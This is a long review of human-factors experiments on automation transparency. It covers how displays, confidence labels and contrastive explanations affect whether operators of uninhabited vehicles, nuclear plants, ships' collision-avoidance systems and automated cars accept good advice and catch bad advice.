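| Operator | Right advice accepted, of 75 | Wrong advice rejected, of 25 | Right choices, of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 | As far towards agreeing as possible |
| Neutral | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 69 | 15 | 84 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Discerning | 69 | 20 | 89 | 2.25 | −0.28 |

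An operator who agrees every time scores 75 per cent without looking at the map. The neutral and agreeable operators are almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong. The agreeable operator makes four more right choices by accepting the aid's advice more readily, but accepts ten wrong plans, compared with the neutral operator's five. Only the discerning operator accepts right advice as often as the agreeable operator and rejects wrong advice as often as the neutral one.

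Whether it is better for an operator to be neutral or agreeable depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad, an operator does best by making the most right choices, which happens when c equals −ln 3 divided by d′, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by three to one. For a d′ of 1.66 that is −0.66, close to the agreeable operator's bias. If accepting a wrong plan is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best value of c is zero.

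When an operator has only two plans to choose from, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Because real missions offer more options, Chen and colleagues list another outcome, in which the operator correctly overrides the system but then makes a wrong adjustment. The two-plan experiments cannot detect that failure, so they provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps an operator find a better plan after rejecting the first.

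### Reasons and projections help, confidence labels do not

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of a mixed group of vehicles and gave them orders for missions with the help of a planning agent. The experiment compared displays at different SAT levels. Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, and people did not take longer or report more workload. However, Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that showing a target classifier's accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classifications but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

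Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students, who each completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. The sparse display had a table in which more important scores had taller rows. The full display also labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score and had bar graphs of the final scores. Above each bar, it showed symbols for the conditions the Recommender had included and the amount it had added or subtracted for each.

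| Average result | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correct-rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. The hit and correct-rejection rates work out to about 82.5 right choices per 100 missions with the sparse display and 86.5 with the full one. Nearly all of the increase comes from accepting good advice.

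The students had also completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender, and chose the right vehicle on about 83 per cent of them. They did about as well with the sparse display, even though the aid gave them a recommendation every time. The comparison is rough because they were still learning the task during practice.

Roughly half the students also saw a label on each mission that described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, which matched how often the Recommender was right (45 of every 50 highly confident missions and 30 of every 50 somewhat confident ones). Students with the labels did no better overall than students without them. The labels affected how willing students were to agree with the Recommender, but did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong. When the label changed from "somewhat"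 to "highly" confident, the hit rate rose from 0.87 to 0.91 and the correct-rejection rate fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

These averages also show that the labels could have added little to the students' accuracy. On highly confident missions, the students chose correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every recommendation. On somewhat confident missions, they chose correctly about 82 per cent of the time, far above the 60 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and checked the rest as well as they did, their overall score would have risen by less than one percentage point, and they would have accepted every wrong plan labelled "highly confident".

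Tatasciore and colleagues expected a low-confidence label to prompt people to study the reasons more closely, so that labels and reasons together would help more than either alone. They found no such effect. A "somewhat confident" label shows the operator when to check, but does not identify the storm that the Recommender missed.

Confidence information did help pilots in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which an aid gave advice about in-flight icing. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. In the vehicle task, low-confidence advice was right more often than wrong, so rejecting all of it would have led to worse decisions. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings in a ship-navigation task.

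### Why bad advice still gets through

The pattern in the 2024 experiment is typical of this group's work. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments comparing sparse and full displays. On average, full displays improved hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. They also made people more inclined to agree and did not improve the correct-rejection rate.

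The mission with the storm suggests a reason. On the full display, the aircraft's bar shows 20 minutes and the boat's shows 24. The aircraft's bar also has a green outline, because the Recommender rates it the better vehicle. Everything on the graph supports the recommendation except that the storm symbol is missing from above the aircraft's bar, and an operator will notice this only by comparing the graph with the map. If the Recommender had been right, an operator could have confirmed its advice by glancing at the same graph. The display therefore helps operators much more in confirming good advice than in catching bad advice.

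An operator who finds an error must also judge whether it matters. In 10 per cent of the missions where its advice was right, the Recommender made a mistake that did not affect which vehicle was better. The researchers included these missions so that people could not just reject a plan whenever they spotted a fault. An operator who notices the missing storm, for example, still has to work out whether 8 minutes changes which vehicle is better.

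The stronger tendency to agree was not necessarily a fault. If both errors are equally serious, the formula for the best bias gives −0.61 with the sparse display and −0.51 with the full one, at the students' average sensitivity. Their actual biases were −0.25 and −0.39. By this standard they agreed too seldom under both displays, and the full display brought them closer to the best value. But in a real mission, accepting a wrong plan might lose a vehicle, while rejecting a good one might only waste fuel. If the first error were three times as serious as the second, the best bias would be zero, and the full display would have moved people further from it. A designer needs to know how serious each error is before treating a higher hit rate as an improvement.

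Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, examined whether showing an aid's reasons matters more when the aid is often wrong. They assigned each of 193 participants to a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable and to either a medium or a full display. The medium display showed final scores, and the full display also showed how the Recommender had calculated them. In each of 120 missions, participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They scored a hit only if they got both right, so someone who accepted good advice without checking it could fail to score.

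With the medium display, people using the weaker aid had a lower hit rate than people using the stronger one, but with the full display that difference disappeared. The calculations let people judge each recommendation on its own merits, so they no longer rejected good advice because of the aid's poor record. Correct decisions were also faster with the full display, averaging 13.5 seconds compared with 18 for the medium one.

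People using the full display still trusted the stronger aid too much. They rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans from the weaker aid but only 65 per cent from the stronger one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less closely, so they may not read an explanation of its errors. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The 11-point drop was significant in a planned comparison, but the analysis of all four groups found no significant effect of reliability on correct rejections. The stronger aid also made errors on only 12 missions, which left few chances to measure how well each person caught them. The results also do not show whether people failed to look at the calculations or looked but misunderstood them, so the researchers recommend tracking eye movements.

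*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants, when their trust was inappropriate, received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display. This feedback did not improve their accuracy, but a fuller display did. A more promising approach might be to list every condition on a vehicle's path next to its bar and mark any that the calculation left out, so that the operator could see the omission without searching the map.

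Not all studies find the same imbalance. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, including six in which people responded to proposals. In three of those six, transparency helped people both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. But Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more transparency lowered both the correct-rejection rate and sensitivity in a vehicle task. Designers therefore cannot assume that giving reasons will help people catch errors, although it sometimes does.

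### Information without a recommendation

If people check less because they already have an answer in front of them, it might be better to give them the information and let them choose. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 142 students. Each student received no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time.

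Students chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with a recommendation and 85 per cent without. Extra information raised accuracy to 91 per cent when it came with a recommendation, but made no significant difference on its own. This contradicts the idea that information is most useful when people have to decide for themselves. However, the direct test of whether a recommendation changed the value of the information was not significant, so the results do not prove that information is more useful with a recommendation.

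People showed some sign of examining the information more closely when they had no recommendation. They judged its accuracy correctly on 94 per cent of missions, compared with 93 per cent when they had a recommendation, a significant but very small difference.

The full display explains the advice and also saves the operator arithmetic. If saving arithmetic were its only benefit, it should also have helped people who chose without a recommendation, but it did not clearly do so. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that people given a recommendation only have to check one answer, which they can do quickly with a graph, while people choosing alone have to weigh all three scores.

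Correct decisions took longest with the medium amount of extra information, at about 20 seconds, compared with about 14 with none and 16 with the large amount. The medium display showed a final score but not how the system had reached it, so anyone who wanted to check the score had to redo the calculation. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions with the fuller display to its simple symbols, and note that other vehicle studies used text or complex graphics that took more effort to read.

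### Letting operators choose the display

An operator who asks for an explanation may read it more carefully than one who receives it automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the full one, and 50 where they could choose between the two.

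The students chose the full display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it. In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before seeing the advice, and those who used both displays chose the full one for missions they found harder. A warning that a mission was high-risk, with a larger loss of bonus for a wrong choice, did not change how often they chose the full display.

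Having the choice did not make people more accurate than having either display all the time. This counts less against the idea than it might, because the full display did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment. In the first, the students saw the conditions for six seconds before the advice appeared, and the sparse and full displays alternated at random, which may have kept them from developing a routine. The second experiment removed both features, and its results were closer to the group's earlier ones.

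The low uptake is still a practical concern. If people ask for reasons only when a mission looks hard, they will not see the reasons behind an error on a mission that looks easy. The storm mission would probably look easy, since one score counts for 80 per cent and the aircraft's listed time is clearly shorter.

Some people may gain nothing from the full display even when it is always available. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports a vehicle experiment with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency improved accuracy only for people with better attention control, which is the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. An average gain of four right choices in 100 could therefore reflect a larger gain for some operators and none for others. A designer who tests a display only on the most capable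 operators may overestimate its value to the rest. Fatigue and competing tasks might also reduce the benefit for one person over a long shift, but this experiment compared different people and cannot show that.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Students choosing between two vehicles have a single task that lasts a few seconds, while operators in a control room must follow a continuing process as other systems act on it. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran with licensed nuclear operators.

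In the first two experiments, automatic systems controlled individual components, and the operators ran the plant and responded when something went wrong. The more transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component and offered further displays with details of the controllers. With this version, operators responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex.

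Operators reported better situation awareness only in the second experiment, when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why. Messages that described only the equipment's behaviour did not have this effect. The reason for a failure matters because a pump that has stopped for lack of power needs a different response from one that has seized. Because the operators rated their own awareness, their faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence that the transparent displays helped.

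In the third experiment, a single automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold. The operators had to monitor it and step in when it was interrupted. In the less transparent version, they worked out what the agent was doing from process measurements. In the more transparent version, separate displays showed the current step, any alerts, the actions to come and the agent's past activity. These displays did not improve operators' awareness, workload or achievement of goals. Operators with the displays detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

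Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may not have had the capacity to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the process. This is plausible, since an operator reading about the agent's next step is not looking at the reactor's temperature. But the component-level experiments also had some separate displays, so separation alone cannot explain the result. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation and gave operators a different role and much more information to follow. To find the cause, researchers would have to put the same information about the plant-wide agent into the main process display and see whether detection recovered.

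A display can therefore accurately describe an automatic system and still leave the operator less aware of the plant. A test with questions only about the agent's current step could easily have missed this loss of awareness.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 and found 1,575 distinct papers. Of these, 17 met their criteria, which included comparing degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and measuring situation awareness, workload or performance. The overall trend favoured transparency, most clearly when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it and could intervene. The trend was unclear when people only watched. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload.

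The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the work, mostly students or local residents. Only four used people with relevant experience, and in two of those the participants were ordinary drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Only five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, so the rest could not show whether improving one worsened another. The studies also reported their statistics too inconsistently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so the reviewers could list only whether results went up, down or stayed the same, not how large the benefits were.

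Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, differ on whether transparency helps. Pharmer and colleagues report that Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency had a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that it also made people depend more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis found no reliable average gain.

These displays and tasks differ so much that an average can conceal opposite effects. Skraaning and Jamieson found that one set of displays improved detection and another worsened it, and a meta-analysis that combined the two might find almost no effect. The positive results also overlap, because several come from the same laboratory, task and pool of students. They support the limited claim that when a person has to accept or reject one recommendation, a compact graph of the calculation behind it usually helps them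 accept good advice. Neither meta-analysis can replace a test of a display that people must watch alongside a continuing process. That test should use the actual job, experienced operators and enough wrong advice to measure how much of it they catch.

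## Supervising a ship's collision avoidance

A ship's collision-avoidance system tracks other vessels, predicts their paths and plans a manoeuvre that keeps clear of them. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) study a supervisor who must either approve the proposed manoeuvre or take control of the vessel. Unlike an operator choosing between two plans for an uninhabited vehicle, a supervisor who rejects the proposal has to find another manoeuvre and steer the ship themselves while the other vessel keeps approaching.

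### What a navigator checks

A navigator needs to know how near the other ship will come. The closest point of approach, or CPA, is the smallest distance there will be between two ships if both keep their course and speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the ships are closest after a time

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance between them is then |r + tv|.

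In a hypothetical encounter, a ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. The relative position is (4, 3) and the relative velocity is (−10, −10), so the ships will be closest in 70/200, or 0.35, hours. That is 21 minutes away, and they will then be about 0.7 miles apart. If the captain wants to keep at least one mile clear, one of the ships has to change course.

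The international collision regulations, or COLREGs, determine which ship that is. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way and should avoid crossing ahead if it can. The other ship stands on, meaning it keeps its course and speed. Two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard, and a ship overtaking another keeps clear of it. In the example, the ship heading north must give way.

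It could turn 60 degrees to starboard, pass behind the other ship and clear it by about 1.9 miles. A turn of only 20 degrees to port (left) would clear it by about 1.6 miles, but would take the ship across the other's bow.

The navigator also has to check that there is room to turn. A shoal, a buoy or a third ship to the east could rule out the starboard turn, even if it would avoid the first ship.

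### Layers of transparency

To judge a proposal on these points, a supervisor needs to know how the system assessed them. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) divides that information into three layers, each adding to the one above it in the table. The contents of the layers come from a goal-directed task analysis that involved observing and interviewing 11 navigators.

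| Layer | What it adds to the radar picture |
|---|---|
| Decision | Planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, current and next course and speed, and whether the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another ship that matters during the manoeuvre in orange, the type of encounter, and the area the ship can reach in the next six minutes |
| Input data | A green circle around every vessel the system has detected, its first classification of each, and the condition of the sensors |

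The system processes this information in the opposite order, from sensor data to decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues start with the decision because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system will avoid the collision. The other two layers are for a supervisor who wants to find out why. Showing everything at once would probably overload supervisors, and the task analysis could not determine when they need each item.

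This order makes it harder to notice a sensor failure. If the sensors miss a small boat, the planned track will look safe and the analysis will seem complete. In the full display the boat has no green circle, but the supervisor has to notice that, just as the vehicle operator had to notice a missing storm symbol.

To test the layers, van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations. In half of them the ship could turn freely, and in the other half obstacles limited its choice. Two licensed navigators checked that the situations were realistic. In a second workshop, two navigators looked at five situations with the layers added and described how they thought the system would resolve each one.

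The experiment that followed involved 34 navigators. Van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), reports that transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. *Public defense* (2024), the University of South-Eastern Norway's summary of the dissertation, says that awareness improved, and that people understood better what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next, and could decide more easily whether to intervene.

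However, in the prepared situations the ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time, and there was no grounding, bad weather or technical failure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the layers help people follow the system when it works than that they help people notice failures.

A second set of simulator tests had more mixed results. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators, and measured their situation awareness with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that improved projection. However, the layers did not raise awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decisions. Supervisors who can see exactly what the ship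 will do next may find it easier to let it proceed, even when its plan is bad.

### Why this manoeuvre and not another

The layers show the system's plan and the information it has. A navigator who would have turned to port also wants to know why the system did not choose to. Jose and colleagues answer this with a contrastive explanation generated from the numbers the system used to choose its manoeuvre.

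Their planner simulates many candidate manoeuvres. Each one adds a fixed change of course and speed to what the autopilot would otherwise do. The planner gives each candidate τ a total cost in the traffic situation S:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

Each f is a candidate's penalty on one objective. The planner's seven objectives cover the risk of collision, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and abrupt changes in what the ship is doing. The planner proposes the candidate with the lowest total, τ*, and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

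The program explains the proposal by comparing it with two foils. One is the original route, which the ship would follow if the autopilot carried on. The other is an alternative with a particular characteristic, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a path closer to the original route. Many candidates may share that characteristic, so the program picks the one with the lowest total cost. For a turn to port, for example, the navigator sees the best port turn the planner could find, which is a fairer comparison than an obviously bad one.

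The program then compares the costs one by one. For a foil τ′, it keeps only the costs on which the proposal does better:

F_exp = { f : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

It selects whichever of these costs has the largest difference, f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*). Jose and colleagues use a single cost to avoid overloading the supervisor.

Finally, the program replaces the cost with a measure that a navigator uses. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, rule compliance becomes the rule number, and course deviation becomes a change of course. A template turns the measure into a short text.

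The table applies the method to the crossing encounter, with invented costs for three of the objectives.

| Cost | Proposal: 60° to starboard | Alternative: 20° to port | Original route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Course deviation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Compared with the port turn, the proposal is better by 1 on collision risk and by 6 on rule compliance, but worse by 2 on course deviation. The explanation therefore cites Rule 15, on crossing ships, which a port turn would break. Compared with the original route, the proposal is better by 7 on collision risk and by 6 on rule compliance, so the explanation for that comparison gives the distance, 1.9 miles instead of 0.7.

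The reason given for the same manoeuvre therefore differs with the foil, as it should. A navigator who asks why the ship cannot continue straight ahead needs to be told about the distance. A navigator who would turn to port instead already knows that the ship must act, and needs to be told about the rule.

An explanation that appears during the turn comes too late for the supervisor to decide whether to approve the turn. The program therefore simulates future traffic in five-second steps until the planner would first leave the original route, and explains that decision in advance. Its predictions of the other ships become less reliable the further ahead it simulates.

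### What the explanation leaves out

The method's explanations include only the criteria on which the proposed manoeuvre does better than the alternative. In the example, the explanation omits that the proposed starboard turn takes the ship 60 degrees off course, while the port turn would take it only 20. A careful reader can find this drawback in the interface's table of the course and speed for each manoeuvre. If there is shallow water to the east, the size of the turn may decide whether the supervisor should approve it.

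The proposal also has the lowest total cost of any candidate, so it must have at least one lower cost than any foil with a higher total. The program can therefore always find a reason for the proposal, and it has no way to give one against it. This would be true even if the sensors had missed a ship or the developers had chosen poor weights for the costs. The explanation accurately describes why the planner ranks one manoeuvre above another, but it is not independent evidence that the proposed manoeuvre is safe.

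The weights can also change which reason the supervisor reads. If the developers raised the weight on rule compliance by a quarter, the original route's cost on that objective would rise from 6 to 7.5. The rule would then replace the distance as the stated reason for leaving the route, although the ships and the proposed turn would be the same.

One remedy would be to add the proposed turn's largest drawback to the text: "A port turn would break Rule 15. The proposed turn takes the ship 40 degrees further off course." The supervisor would have more to read but could compare the two manoeuvres without searching the table. Jose and colleagues did not test this version.

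### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the videos. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions and answered others in their own words.

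All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with one vessel. In the third encounter, with two vessels coming head-on, three of the four declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and then take an alternative manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule. The remaining officer accepted. One participant reported that seeing the alternative had made it easier to accept the proposal in that encounter. In the fourth encounter, one officer declined.

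The three refusals show a limit of the method that better wording would not remove. Officers can agree a manoeuvre by radio, which may make it sensible even if it would otherwise break a rule. The planner had no such option among its candidates, so its explanation could not cover the plan these officers had in mind. The refusals also show that the officers did not approve a plan just because it came with a reason. The study did not score the decisions, so it is unknown whether they were right to decline.

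The officers generally rated the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or decline. The interface lacked a camera view and the chart and radar plotting tools that navigators normally have.

Their answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations gave them more to process. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the planned path was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest that supervisors might do better if they could ask for explanations. But students in the vehicle experiments who had this option often left the fuller display closed.

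The researchers had picked the alternative for each encounter, but three of the four officers wanted to choose it themselves. One officer considered slower-speed alternatives unnecessary because ships seldom slow down to avoid a collision. Participants also asked for alternatives with different passing distances and times.

A study this small can find problems in a prototype but cannot measure its benefits. Nobody supervised the system without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations changed any of the sixteen decisions. Jose and colleagues note that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty.

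The conditions were also easy. The simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat, the system knew exactly where the other vessels were, and there was no shallow water, so the officers never had to check for room to turn. One officer expected the comparison to be more valuable on a large ship that responds slowly, where a poor choice is harder to correct.

### Importance scores for speed and rudder

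*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a larger survey of seafarers about a different kind of explanation. Jirak and colleagues recruited respondents through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and some of the others were students.

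Respondents imagined that they were the master of a ship and had just arrived on the bridge to find another vessel close by. They looked at chart and traffic images and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same situation with the output of a "maritime assistant", which gave its decision and importance scores for speed and rudder. The first scenario had a clear answer under the rules. The second was more ambiguous, with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The researchers simulated the assistant by preparing its output in advance.

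People found the output easy to understand, but they tended to disagree that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing it (the median answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5). Agreement was slightly higher in the ambiguous scenario.

This does not show that the explanations failed. The assistant was never wrong, and respondents' own answers mostly matched the expected ones, so few people had reason to change their minds. To test whether the scores help, researchers would need some situations where the navigator's first decision is wrong and the assistant is right, and others where the assistant is wrong.

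Another reason to doubt that the scores would help in those situations is that a high score for the rudder, like the battery score for the rover, leaves out what the decision depends on: which ship the system is avoiding, how far away it will pass and which rule applies. The contrastive message in the crossing example contains less detail about the system's calculation, but it gives the navigator a rule to check.

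Some respondents thought that the assistant could give young officers confidence and free up time to consider factors it had missed. Others feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves, or that faulty sensors and false GPS signals would lead to wrong advice. Jirak and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the clear and the ambiguous scenario. The survey used still images, so respondents never saw the assistant perform well or badly as traffic developed.

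### Explaining the aid before the task

Before going on watch, a supervisor can learn how a system weighs its objectives. Pharmer and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in the first of two experiments with a simple collision-avoidance game. The 72 participants, all psychology students, played online. In each encounter, another ship approached, and after 16 seconds an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had 8 seconds to stop the action and choose. Across 40 encounters, the aid gave wrong advice in 4 of the 32 that required a turn.

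Caskade added up three penalties, much like the planner that Jose and colleagues used. It gave equal weight to passing too close, straying from the original course and breaking the collision rules. Before they began, the students learned that the aid considered these three attributes, but not how it combined them.

Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues (2020), in which the aid's advice was based only on distance and efficiency. Students in that experiment had also learned the collision rules, and they often rejected the aid's advice to turn left across the other ship's path. If students know that the aid factors in the rule, they have a better reason to accept its advice to make an exception.

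| Share of advice that students followed | Earlier experiment | Experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| All correct advice to turn | 66% | 72% |
| Wrong advice to turn | 85% | 68% |

Students followed more good advice and less bad advice, as intended. But the later experiment also changed the aid, which now took the rules into account, and the scoring, which now depended partly on following them. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to give two groups the same aid and explain it to only one. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Pharmer and colleagues give another figure, 63 per cent, for compliance with advice to turn left in the earlier experiment, and compliance did not rise above that figure in the later one.

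Pharmer and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about performance. In the abstract and the discussion of the first experiment, they credit the explanation with better performance, measured by how far apart the ships passed. In the general discussion, they report that the distances were equivalent to those in the earlier experiment and that the expected improvement "was not confirmed". They suggest that the aid may have been only slightly better than an unaided person, in which case following it more often would not help much.

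The students were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 72 per cent of correct turn advice and 68 per cent of wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. At those average rates, d′ is only about 0.1. Knowing which attributes an aid uses may persuade people to take its advice seriously, but it does not show them when that advice is wrong for a particular encounter.

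### Showing confidence during the task

The second experiment tested information that might help with a particular encounter. All 56 students received the same kind of explanation beforehand, and half also saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. The aid now gave correct advice in 24 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. It erred more often when a left and a right turn would leave the ships at similar distances, which made the encounter harder to judge.

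| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was wrong | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 0% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 27% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 41% | 64% |

The last column combines students with and without the ratings, because the ratings made no significant difference to compliance, passing distance or trust. Students who saw the ratings followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice, and the others followed 51 per cent. That difference was not significant either, but it does not suggest that the ratings helped people catch errors.

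The aid's confidence ratings were lower when it was less reliable, but they greatly understated the difference. The aid was always right in easy encounters and right about 59 per cent of the time in difficult ones, while its displayed confidence ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent. Students had little reason to treat a rating of 67 per cent very differently from one of 77 per cent. This may be one reason the ratings had no effect, so the experiment is weaker evidence against accurate ratings.

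The students followed the aid less in difficult encounters, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers think the students saw the results of each turn, noticed the aid's mistakes in these encounters and lost trust in it there. They add that the students may also have been overconfident in their own judgment.

The ships passed closer together when students rejected the aid's wrong advice (about 21 pixels apart on the screen) than when they followed it (about 57). Advice was classed as right or wrong on distance, efficiency and the rules combined, so wrong advice could still be safe. A designer who counted only how often people overrode errors could mistake a more dangerous result for a better one.

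Ratings of trust would not have revealed this. In the first experiment, trust and compliance correlated at 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often people followed the aid. The correlations in the second experiment were higher, at 0.59 with the ratings and 0.67 without them, but still left more than half of the variation unexplained. The survey's finding that seafarers trusted the assistant equally in both scenarios is therefore weak evidence about what they would do on a bridge.

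Pharmer and colleagues suggest that a display could instead predict the outcome of each manoeuvre, or compare the distances at which the ships would pass. In the crossing example, the navigator would see passing distances of 1.9 miles for the starboard turn and 1.6 for the port turn. Both are above the captain's one-mile minimum, so the navigator would know the choice between them depends on the collision rule and the room to turn.

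## Telling a driver what an automated car is doing

The two ships in the crossing example were 21 minutes from their closest approach, but a driver may have seven seconds to take over from an automated car. That was the warning time in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology in which the car could not handle a crash on the road ahead. Drivers spend part of that time getting back to the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 520 take-overs in which the mean time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies and averaged 2.72. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

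The information a person in an automated car needs depends on what they must decide and how quickly they must act. SAE, an engineering society, grades driving automation by how much it leaves to the person. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and may have to step in without any prompt. At level 3, the driver can read or watch a video until the car signals them to take over. At level 4, the car deals with its own failures under the conditions it can handle, so the person is in effect a passenger.

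| Situation | What the person must decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a car that steers itself (level 2) | Whether to step in | What the car has detected, where it is about to go, and whether the road ahead is within its limits |
| Taking over on request (level 3) | Whether to brake or steer, and which way | That they must act now, where the hazard is, and which actions are safe |
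| Riding as a passenger (level 4) | Nothing about the driving | Why the car did something unexpected, and whether it has the situation in hand |

### A car that brakes by itself

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) studied a simpler kind of automation, in which a person drives and the car brakes in an emergency. In a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang, 64 university students drove a 12-kilometre course of city, suburban and highway roads. When debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, the car braked automatically. One group heard a voice say "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

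The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times drivers ran over the edge of the road differed significantly. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking did this most often, 2.81 times on average, and those who heard both the action and the reason did it least often, 1.06 times. Drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", kept to the road about as well as those who heard nothing. The study is therefore stronger evidence that announcing only the action does harm than that giving only the reason helps. One significant result among six measures could also be partly luck.

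Drivers felt best about "Obstacle ahead" and worst about the combined message, judging by their ratings of how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had been. This result is less certain than it looks because the printed averages run in the opposite direction from the text's description, and the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, not the reported value below 0.001. Drivers also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable when the message included a reason.

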